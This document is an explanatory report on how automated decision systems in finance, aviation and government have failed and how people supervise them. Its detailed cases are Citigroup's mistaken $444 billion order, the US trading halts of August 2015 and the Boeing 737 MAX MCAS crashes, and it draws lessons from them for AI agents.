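# Automated decision systems in finance, aviation, retail and government since 2015, and what their failures teach about AI agents

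## What automated decision systems are and how people supervise them

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions or triggers actions about people, trades, flights or sales, with little or no human judgment in each case. Banks use these systems to grant credit and block suspicious payments. On aircraft, they adjust the controls in flight. Shops use them with security cameras, and governments use them to work out who qualifies for a benefit and who owes money back. Most systems in use since 2015 have followed fixed rules or used narrow statistical models. AI agents, which are built on language models and choose their own steps towards a goal, now do some of the same work. The older systems have a long and closely documented history of failure, but how much of it applies to agents is an open question, because agents work differently from rules or scores.

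Official definitions of automated decision systems differ in scope. British data protection law attaches special duties to automated decision-making (ADM), a term that the country's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets narrowly. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to that law, software makes a decision only when it evaluates information about a person, not when it applies a rule that a human has already set. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is broader. It covers everything from hand-written rules to generative AI, including software that only gives an official a score or a summary, but it excludes the mechanical application of a clear legal criterion such as a minimum age of 18. A study of failures should include these mechanical applications too, because a faulty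 rule does damage whether or not a regulator would call the result a decision, and several of the worst failures since 2015 came from software that only followed rules.

### Three kinds of system

A shop's card terminal follows fixed rules. The business decides in advance which payment cards it takes, and the terminal accepts or rejects each card accordingly. The ICO uses this example to show what falls outside its definition. Because every condition is written down, the same card always gets the same answer, and anyone who can read the rules can predict it. Such a system goes wrong when a rule is mistaken or a situation comes up that its author did not foresee. Simple logic can still be used where the stakes are very high. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* points out that the flight software implicated in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved no machine learning.

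*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers build the statistical model a bank uses to score loan applicants. They run a machine-learning algorithm over the transactions of past customers, including some who repaid their loans and some who did not. The algorithm finds patterns associated with repayment and produces a model that takes a new customer's transactions and returns the probability that the customer will repay. Nobody writes the rule that links the transactions to the score, and managers or auditors may be unable to understand it, but the model can do nothing beyond returning that number.

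AI agents have a wider range of outputs. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines them as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, use tools when a goal calls for them and adapt as conditions change. Personal assistants are an everyday example. OpenAI's Dots proactively complete tasks on a user's computer, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Both Dots and Meta's rival product Muse can access the user's emails, logins and calendar, according to Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. If a user asks such an assistant to move a dentist's appointment, it might search the inbox for the confirmation, log in to the clinic's booking page and write to a colleague about a clash, without anyone having specified those steps in advance. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*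 (2025) refers to "previously undefined actions" and argues, from a review of agent products and research, that the risks to people grow as users give up more control.

In practice, organizations combine these kinds of system. For example, a bank uses its model with a fixed rule, such as refusing everyone below a certain score, and an agent can call both as tools.

### One decision, from data to appeal

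Suppose a customer applies to the bank for a loan. The model takes the customer's transaction history as input and estimates, say, an 85 percent chance of repayment. The bank still has to choose a cut-off, which should depend on what it stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the probability of repayment, *g* the profit on a repaid loan and *l* the loss on an unpaid one. Lending is profitable on average when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*, or equivalently when *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*). With invented figures of $500 for the profit and $4,500 for the loss, the cut-off is 90 percent. The bank therefore refuses every applicant who scores 85 percent, although 85 of every 100 of them would have repaid if the model's estimates are sound.

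The next step is to act on the decision. If a loan is refused, the applicant gets a letter. Other decisions take effect immediately, as when a bank's fraud software freezes an account and the customer finds out at the supermarket checkout.

The last stage is the appeal. When a system makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, British law entitles the customer to information about the decision, a chance to give their side, a review by a person with the power to change the outcome, and a way to contest it (ICO, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). The information must be about that specific decision. A refused borrower might need to know which data the bank processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified, because otherwise they would have nothing definite to dispute. The lender has a month to act on the request, and can take two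 more if the case is complex.

Real systems seldom contain a single decision as clear as this. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* includes a five-month field study of a programme to prevent falls among older people, run by a local authority in England. The software uses social workers' case notes to estimate who is likely to have a risk of falling noted in the next nine months. It sends the names of people who score above a threshold to a call centre, whose staff ring each person and choose a suitable service. Members of the project team kept reminding one another that the caller, not the software, decided each person's care. A colleague who handled data privacy suggested that passing on the names was already a decision. The colleague had a point, because people who score below the threshold get no call, so the call centre staff never consider their needs.

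### Where a person can stand

In human review before action, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager looks at the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. For the review to count as meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer of every decision to have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's limitations and weigh the relevant data. Spot checks don't qualify because some decisions go through unseen, and neither does having designed the software, because the designer knew nothing of the individual case.

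Under human monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as a safety driver does in a self-driving test car. Monitoring takes less labour per decision than review, so organisations choose it for fast or numerous actions, but it works only if the person notices trouble in time and has working controls.

A person can also correct decisions afterwards, through appeals, audits or checks on a sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, is wary of relying on samples. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the harm may have happened by the time a reviewer finds an error, and that people outside the sample may never learn that they were harmed. Delay does more harm at scale, because a fault such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people, as the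 ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns. Whether late correction is good enough depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the result, which is possible for a refused loan but not for a plane crash.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the rare, hard cases. Those people also lose the routine work that kept them in practice. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching a screen may have only a novice's skill when something goes wrong and they must take over, even though the job then requires more skill than usual.

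Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and cockpits, where the first supervisors had once done the job by hand. Bainbridge added that later generations would not have those skills. The same applies in an office, where a caseworker who arrives after the software never learned to work without it. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. And if the computer has the job because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a human can, the human cannot check its work as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

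Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says the causes include trust in a system that performs difficult calculations and fear of overruling a recommendation that later proves correct. The EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

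### Limits, stops and false alarms

A hard limit blocks an action without relying on anyone's attention, and the operator cannot override it. A soft limit only displays a warning, which the operator can override. If a trader types an order with three zeros too many, a hard limit blocks the order, while a soft limit asks the trader to confirm it. Firms keep soft limits because unusual orders are sometimes right, but traders who see many warnings about harmless orders learn to click past the warning on a harmful one. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, gives guidance on such pre-trade controls in a briefing on algorithmic trading, a subject it took up with national authorities after a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022.

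A kill switch immediately halts a system or withdraws its pending actions. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, rules on algorithmic trading require firms to maintain one that immediately withdraws unexecuted orders. It does not reverse completed trades. Stopping a system can also be unsafe. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air needs someone or something to stabilise it. An organisation that installs a kill switch therefore has to know what state the system will be in shortly after someone uses it.

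It also needs a fallback, a slower or manual way of working while the automated system is down. For example, staff might take details over the phone and type them in. A fallback handles less work per hour, so a queue builds up. It also depends on people who remember how to do the job.

Many organisations also keep a second automated system in reserve. The backup doesn't help in a common-cause failure, where one fault disables both systems. For example, a power cut stops two servers that share a power supply. Two copies of the same program will usually fail in the same way when given the same unexpected input, so the second copy protects against broken hardware but hardly at all against a mistake in the code.

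A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, such as a legitimate card payment that a bank's software stops as fraud. Even an accurate system can produce mostly false positives when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and software catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest payments. It flags 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so about eleven of every twelve alerts are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to welfare fraud and shoplifting. An organisation learns its error rates through validation, in which people independent of a model's builders test it before and during use. The EDPS warns that organisations may skimp on testing when they expect human reviewers to catch the mistakes.

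### The choice of cases

The seven cases below come from finance, aviation, government, retail and the recent use of AI agents, and some combine two related episodes. A public inquiry, a regulator's finding or detailed reporting documents each one. Without such a record, outsiders can rarely tell what the software did, who was supposed to be watching it and what that person could have changed.

Cases chosen this way can show how automated systems fail but not how often, because failures lead to inquiries while successes leave almost no record. Traffic lights, for example, are automated and most societies have adapted to them well, but no one holds an inquiry into a junction where they worked. Figures on use do not measure how many decisions were wrong. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites surveys from 2024 in which 1 percent of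 British businesses, and 10 percent of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. Among financial firms, 75 percent reported using AI, and 55 percent of their AI applications involved automated decisions. By November 2025 a public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools in British government.

Some kinds of failure also come to light more easily than others. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* contrasts an automated train, whose failures people can see, with a fare system that may overcharge certain passengers for years before anyone spots the pattern. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because some types of error are reported more readily than others. The documented cases probably over-represent sudden, visible breakdowns and harms that reached enough people to cause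 a scandal.

A few of the systems started running before 2015. This report includes them because organisations kept using them after that year, or because courts, regulators or inquiries judged them after it.

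## Finance: Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion order and the trading halts of August 2015

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's software stopped most of the order but sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. On 24 August 2015, by contrast, an automatic safeguard on American stock exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, and some traders complained that the pauses made the disorder worse. In both cases, the software followed fixed rules and mostly did what its designers intended.

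### How $58 million became $444 billion

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order almost minute by minute.

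The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells clients products that track shares or an index and then trades the underlying shares to offset its risk. That morning the desk received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to falling prices, so the trader planned to begin by selling $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to build such a basket of shares was not working. At 8:54 the trader entered the sale directly into the desk's order system.

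The order system accepts the size of a basket either as a dollar value in the "Notional" field or as a number of index units in the "Quantity" field. The trader typed 58 million into "Quantity". One unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so a $58 million basket would have been about 7,500 units. The software generated orders to sell 349 stocks in 13 countries, worth $444 billion in all.

The trader checked the total, but in a field that was not working properly. The field normally multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one. An error message or a blank field would have been safer than a default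 price that made the total look correct.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, 65 from hard limits and 646 from soft limits. Only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down. The hard limits still removed 58 orders worth $248 billion.

One of the soft limits applied to the value of the whole basket, which was worth thousands of times the limit's $100 million threshold. The warning for this limit was at the bottom of the list, and instead of an amount it showed a message that the total could not be found for lack of market data. This was a small common-cause failure, because missing price data had spoiled both the field that the trader relied on and the warning that might have corrected it.

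A last window then asked for confirmation. It listed 291 remaining orders with a total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The rest went to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Closed markets or missing data stopped some orders there | 7 | $7 billion |
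| The remainder reached the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended some orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The others stayed open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The seven orders in the fourth row explain why published accounts differ. The PRA emphasises the $196 billion that left the order system. In a shorter public statement, the FCA (2024) counted the seven among the orders that Citigroup's controls had blocked, giving $255 billion blocked and $189 billion sent to the algorithm. The law firm Linklaters says in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that automated systems blocked 95 percent of the order, a figure that fits only if it includes the orders suspended after trading had begun.

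The algorithm split each order into small pieces and spread them over the rest of the day to match the usual pattern of trading. Traders use this method to get a price close to the day's average. Here it also limited the damage, because in just under 14 minutes the algorithm sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it had received. An algorithm that sold as fast as the exchanges allowed would have left the trader far less time to stop it.

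Citigroup's sales came on a British public holiday, when fewer people were trading. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close. The regulators say only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, which included the flash crash in the Nordic markets. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader noticed the mistake after opening a risk system at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if they fell, growing quickly and concentrated in Europe. The trader went back to the order system and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

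### Why the safeguards let the order through

A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have cancelled all 349 orders before any reached a market. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but Citigroup never extended it to the London desk. A second hard limit, which rejected any order larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume, would also have prevented the sale, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that went straight to exchanges. Orders that passed through its algorithms had a soft limit of 30 percent.

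Citigroup's main hard limit in London was $2 billion per stock, which was too high to catch the error. The mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion per stock across 349 stocks, so a typical order in it fell under the limit. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock. A limit has to leave room for a desk's largest genuine trades, but this one allowed an order about 12,000 times the average size in that morning's intended sale.

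Citigroup cut the limit per stock to $250 million on 5 May and added the $4 billion limit on whole baskets on 13 May. London had lacked a basket limit for nine years, and Citigroup installed one within eleven days of the mistaken order, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain why it had been missing.

The soft limits failed because traders had learned to expect the warning window. In November 2020, a faulty software update put the wrong price limits on a basket of orders, and a trader on the same desk closed the window and sent them, causing a minor loss. The trader told Citigroup that the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup kept the design, which mixed hard and soft warnings in one list and let traders dismiss the soft ones unread.

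Linklaters treats the design of the screens as central to the incident. This is a strong argument because the layout made the first error easy to make and hid the warnings about it. But the final window was short and showed the correct figure of $196 billion, and the trader still accepted it, having already seen the expected number once and dismissed a list of warnings. Better screens would have made someone more likely to notice the error, but the New York limit would have worked even if nobody noticed.

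Citigroup also had two teams that monitored trading in real time. The first was short of staff, with a post vacant for a year, and was on leave that morning. At 8:48, six minutes before the trader typed the order, it handed over to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, that desk's monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order entering the algorithm, all of them above $25 million. Staff could have seen from the display that the orders came from one desk and one trader. Nobody on the covering desk raised the alarm, although its own system held the explanation for the fall in prices. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, rang other desks and searched the newswires for a cause.

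The other team watched for disorderly markets through separate software, which filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The remaining eight made the problem seem small. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when no reply came. Both teams were assigned to monitor throughout the incident, but neither helped stop the order.

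Some controls inside the trading system suspended 242 orders while the algorithm was selling. One of them halted sales of a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. At 15 percent, the control suspended only eight orders. The PRA concluded that the 5 percent limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

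### What Citigroup had tested, and what it already knew

Citigroup tested the controls in each of its systems separately, but never tested the whole path of a trade from the order screen through the algorithm to an exchange. An outside expert whom the PRA required Citigroup to appoint identified this gap after the incident. Such a test could have shown that one route lacked a control that another had, or what would happen to an extremely large basket once it had passed the first screen.

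An earlier incident shows why separate tests were not enough. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off some checks in the software that routes orders to exchanges, because another system had already performed them. Because of a bug, the change also disabled a control against duplicate orders and two other controls. Four months later the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second, and it generated more than a million before staff cancelled them. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup did, because Citigroup's own monitoring depended on alerts from the disabled duplicate-order control.

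Citigroup had also received more direct warnings. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the European business reviewed traders' overrides of soft limits in several systems, including the one that the Delta One desk used. They warned that mistaken orders could reach the market and disrupt it. The same month, the PRA wrote to the firms it supervises about the need for automatic limits on large trades. The PRA criticised Citigroup's controls in its yearly feedback in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and raised preventive controls again in January 2022. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business also changed the maximum trade size in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, although only 31 of the changes raised it.

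Citigroup acted on much of this criticism. A 2021 review of its own controls led to 59 planned improvements, and by May 2022 it had corrected a large majority of the problems in the auditors' reports. The regulator acknowledged progress more than once. But a long programme of repairs can leave the most dangerous problem unfixed if nobody ranks the repairs by what each would prevent. The limit on baskets, already in use in New York, would have been a good candidate to put first.

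The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling early. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA based its fine partly on the London desks' revenue since May 2013, when New York got its limit. In effect, it treated the failure to copy that safeguard in London as a nine-year breach.

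### The pauses of 24 August 2015

Citigroup lacked a stop at the right level, but US markets had a rule that stopped trading very often in August 2015. Exchanges introduced this "limit up-limit down" rule in 2013 in response to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (2016), a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) paper by Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, explains how the rule works.

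The rule sets a band around each security's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share averaging $100, the band in 2015 ran from $95 to $105 for most of the day, and from $90 to $110 in the first 15 and last 25 minutes, when prices move more. No trade may occur outside the band. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to the bottom of the band, buyers have 15 seconds to take all the offers at that price, or sellers to withdraw them, and trading continues if they do. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for at least five minutes. The same process applies in reverse when a price rises to the top of the band.

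On Monday 24 August 2015, after turmoil in Asian markets, investors sent American exchanges a huge number of orders to sell at whatever price was available. Many probably came from stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. These simple automated decisions work badly when many trigger at once. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) describes a financial adviser, Theodore Feight, whose orders were set to sell clients' holdings after a 15 percent fall. Prices were dropping so fast that the holdings sold at a loss of about 30 percent.

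Trading paused 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 times on a typical day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, counted 1,058 of those pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, InvestmentNews reports. These products trade like shares, but most hold a collection of other assets, such as the shares in an index. Four-fifths of all exchange-traded products had no pauses, but 79 of those listed on NYSE Arca, the NYSE's electronic exchange, had five or more each.

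Pauses in some shares can cause a fund that holds them to pause too. Specialist trading firms called market makers keep the price of a fund that holds, say, 100 different shares close to the value of those shares. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares, or something that moves with them, and their buying pushes the fund's price back up. To do this, they need current prices for the shares and the ability to trade them. When some of the shares have paused, a firm has to guess their value and cannot fully protect itself against a wrong guess, so it offers a lower price for the fund or stops trading it. With fewer buyers, the fund drops to the bottom of its own price band and pauses, which removes another price that traders elsewhere were using.

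Several safeguards, each protecting one firm or one security, together removed buyers from the falling market that morning. Market makers told the NYSE's researchers that they had wanted to buy more but that these safeguards got in the way. Trading pauses and late openings hid share prices. Because exchanges could cancel clearly mistaken trades, a firm risked having its purchase cancelled while its matching sale stood. Some firms reached their own risk limits and needed a person to raise them. The researchers also thought that some automated trading systems had probably mistaken real prices for faulty data and shut down.

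Trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7 percent, but this safeguard never triggered. The biggest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8 percent, while the published index fell only 5.2 percent. The likely reason for the gap, according to an SEC staff research note reproduced in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, is that the index takes prices only from each share's home exchange. The NYSE had opened just 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. An automatic halt can therefore fail because its input is out of date, even if its threshold and code are sound. It is unclear whether a general halt would have helped, since fear of one was among the reasons market makers gave for holding back.

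### Did the pauses make the disorder worse?

The best evidence against the pauses is that more than 60 percent of them came when prices were rising. Of those, 88 percent came after 9:45, when the bands narrowed to half their opening width. A fund could fall from $100 to $90 within the wide band, but once the band narrowed, it could rise only to $94.50 before hitting the new limit, so a quick return to $100 could set off two pauses. One market maker described this to the NYSE's researchers as "'elevator down' at the open and 'stairs up' at 9:45". Faulty starting prices caused other needless pauses. If a security opened without a trade, the rule centred its first band on the midpoint between the offers to buy and sell, which could be far from any sensible price when few people were trading.

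The pauses are harder to blame for the initial collapse. QQQ, a large fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 index, held only shares that opened on time at 9:30. It still traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, and the number of its shares on offer at the best prices was about 80 percent below normal that day. The NYSE had an interest in this example because critics partly blamed its late openings for the trouble, but the fact comes from SEC staff.

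The funds SPY, VOO and IVV all track the S&P 500, so they hold essentially the same shares and faced the same pauses and late openings in them. The research firm Cornerstone found that SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures, while IVV deviated wildly and paused twice (*Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015*, SEC, 2017). Trouble with the underlying shares cannot by itself explain why only IVV broke down.

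Between IVV's two pauses, the gap between its best buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times its normal size, compared with about six times for the other two funds. The first pause may have driven traders away, or traders may have already left, which would have caused both the pauses and the gap. The data are not enough to tell which. In Cornerstone's sample, pauses affected one of the 48 most heavily traded funds and 66 of the 287 least traded, which is consistent with thin trading coming first. However, Cornerstone called its work exploratory and did not test for cause.

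Over a longer period the rule seems to have helped. SEC economists Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (2017) that large, short-lived price swings were less frequent under the rule than when individual shares had no such protection. But they compared whole periods, so a single market-wide shock had little effect on their results. Most likely, the pauses prevented some trades at absurd prices and delayed the recovery of a minority of funds, while a shortage of buyers caused most of the initial damage.

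### What the exchanges changed

The exchanges kept the pauses but changed how they begin and end. Since July 2016, when a security opens without a trade, its first price band has been based on an earlier price, normally the previous close. NYSE researchers had estimated that this would eliminate 80 to 90 percent of spurious pauses, and the number of such pauses fell sharply.

The rules for reopening a security after a pause also needed work. In 2015, pauses ended mainly by the clock, and a security that reopened with too few buyers could soon pause again. If the home exchange had not reopened a security within ten minutes, other exchanges could resume trading it anyway. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade association, argued in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that this lack of coordination may have contributed to the day's problems. Under changes described in the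 Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Thirteenth Amendment* (2017), trading cannot restart anywhere until the home exchange has reopened the security and a new price band is in place. The home exchange holds an auction to find a price at which buyers and sellers balance. If it finds none, it extends the pause and gradually widens the range of prices it will accept.

The last change removed the wider bands used at the start of the day, which had narrowed abruptly at 9:45. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) reports that, based on past data, this could raise the number of shares reaching a band in those first 15 minutes from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The exchanges expected fewer in practice because traders would adjust. The SEC accepted the risk, reasoning that wide bands allow trades at bad prices while narrow ones interrupt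 the search for good prices. It required the exchanges to report on the results and made the whole scheme permanent, with quarterly and annual reviews. By then, the new reopening procedure had coped with volatile trading in February 2018 but had not been tested by another morning like the one in August 2015.

### The rules on limits, testing and kill switches

Citigroup's failures broke rules that were already in force. RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's main financial markets law, MiFID II, sets out the detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. It has applied since 2018, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. According to the FCA's summary of the main duties, firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages their systems send. They must test systems fully before use, including their connection to each exchange, and a designated senior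 manager must authorise any launch or major update. They must also monitor all their trading in real time and maintain a kill switch.

The rules let each firm set its own limits, provided they are "suitable to the business". Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock shows that having a limit gives little protection if it is set too high. Regulators can judge a limit after an accident, but beforehand they depend largely on the firm's own judgment. The PRA interpreted the duty to test systems fully more strictly, and found that Citigroup had breached it by testing its systems only one at a time.

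RTS 6 also allows very large orders that are genuine. A firm may release an order that its controls have blocked, but only as a temporary exception, after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. The decision is therefore not left to whoever may have made the mistake. Citigroup's soft limits left it to the trader, who dismissed 646 warnings with one click.

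Firms must assess their own compliance every year and produce a validation report that covers their algorithms, controls and stress tests. Separate rules govern how banks validate the statistical models they use for lending and similar decisions. Regulators also examine groups of firms directly. In a 2018 report, the FCA called on firms to do more to identify and reduce the risks of their algorithmic trading, and it later counted that report against Citigroup when setting the fine. In 2025 it reviewed the controls of ten trading firms.

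A kill switch can't stop an algorithm until someone notices the problem and uses it. For the first ten minutes, nobody at Citigroup knew that there was anything to cancel. After the trader saw the wrong position at 9:07, it took about another three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order. The algorithm sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute. A firm can use such a rate to estimate in advance what a late reaction would cost.

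## Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot as the last safeguard

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died, and a diver died in the search for the Lion Air victims. In both crashes, flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading. The safety of the 737 MAX depended on pilots recognising such a fault and correcting it within seconds, whereas Citigroup's trader had about 15 minutes to find and cancel a mistaken order.

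### What MCAS did

Boeing called the software the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is flying at a high angle of attack. Boeing defines the angle of attack as the difference between the direction of the nose and the angle of the oncoming wind. If it grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. MCAS countered the engines' upward push by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

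The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both inquiries because the aircraft were American-built, describes how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS moved the stabiliser only when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. Pilots could stop or reverse its movement with electric switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they used the switches. If a sensor was stuck at a false high value, this could repeat indefinitely.

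The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The first version of MCAS, meant for sharp manoeuvres at high speed, also required an unusually high g-force, so a false sensor reading alone could not trigger it. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and dropped the g-force condition, since the g-force at those speeds would not be high even when the system was needed. Boeing did not replace that condition with a comparison of the two sensors.

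### Three flights with a false reading

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of the aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued throughout the flight. The two sides of the cockpit also showed different speeds and altitudes, because the computers use the angle of attack to calculate both.

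Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew what to do. They used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The captain wrote up several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the moving stabiliser or the switches.

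A new crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning and met the same faults. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered it each time with their electric switches but never disconnected the motor. They did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain partly corrected the movement. Five seconds after that, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The captain fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first.

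The Ethiopian crew then used the cutout switches. These worked as a kill switch, but they left the stabiliser where it was and also disconnected the pilots' own electric controls, the quickest way to move it back. The engines were still near take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the stabiliser's hand wheel very hard to turn. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric corrections, so someone had probably reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

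| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| MCAS activations | Several | More than 20 | 4 |
| Cutout switches | Crew used them and left the motor off | Crew did not use them | Crew used them, then apparently reconnected the motor |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed after 13 minutes, 189 dead | Crashed after 6 minutes, 157 dead |

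### How the safety case relied on the pilot

Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approves an airliner's design, the manufacturer must list the possible failures and rate each one as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs against it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which meant it might reduce control or add to the crew's work but should not destroy the aircraft.

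That rating assumed that the pilots would respond promptly and correctly. The NTSB explains that Boeing expected crews to recognise the fault readily, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately rebalance the aircraft and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. Boeing used these assumptions, which were consistent with FAA guidance, for all its models.

The argument was circular. Boeing rated the failure as only "major" because it expected pilots to respond to it. That rating made a single sensor acceptable, and relying on a single sensor made it more likely that pilots would have to respond. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have used a design in which one faulty part could cause that failure.

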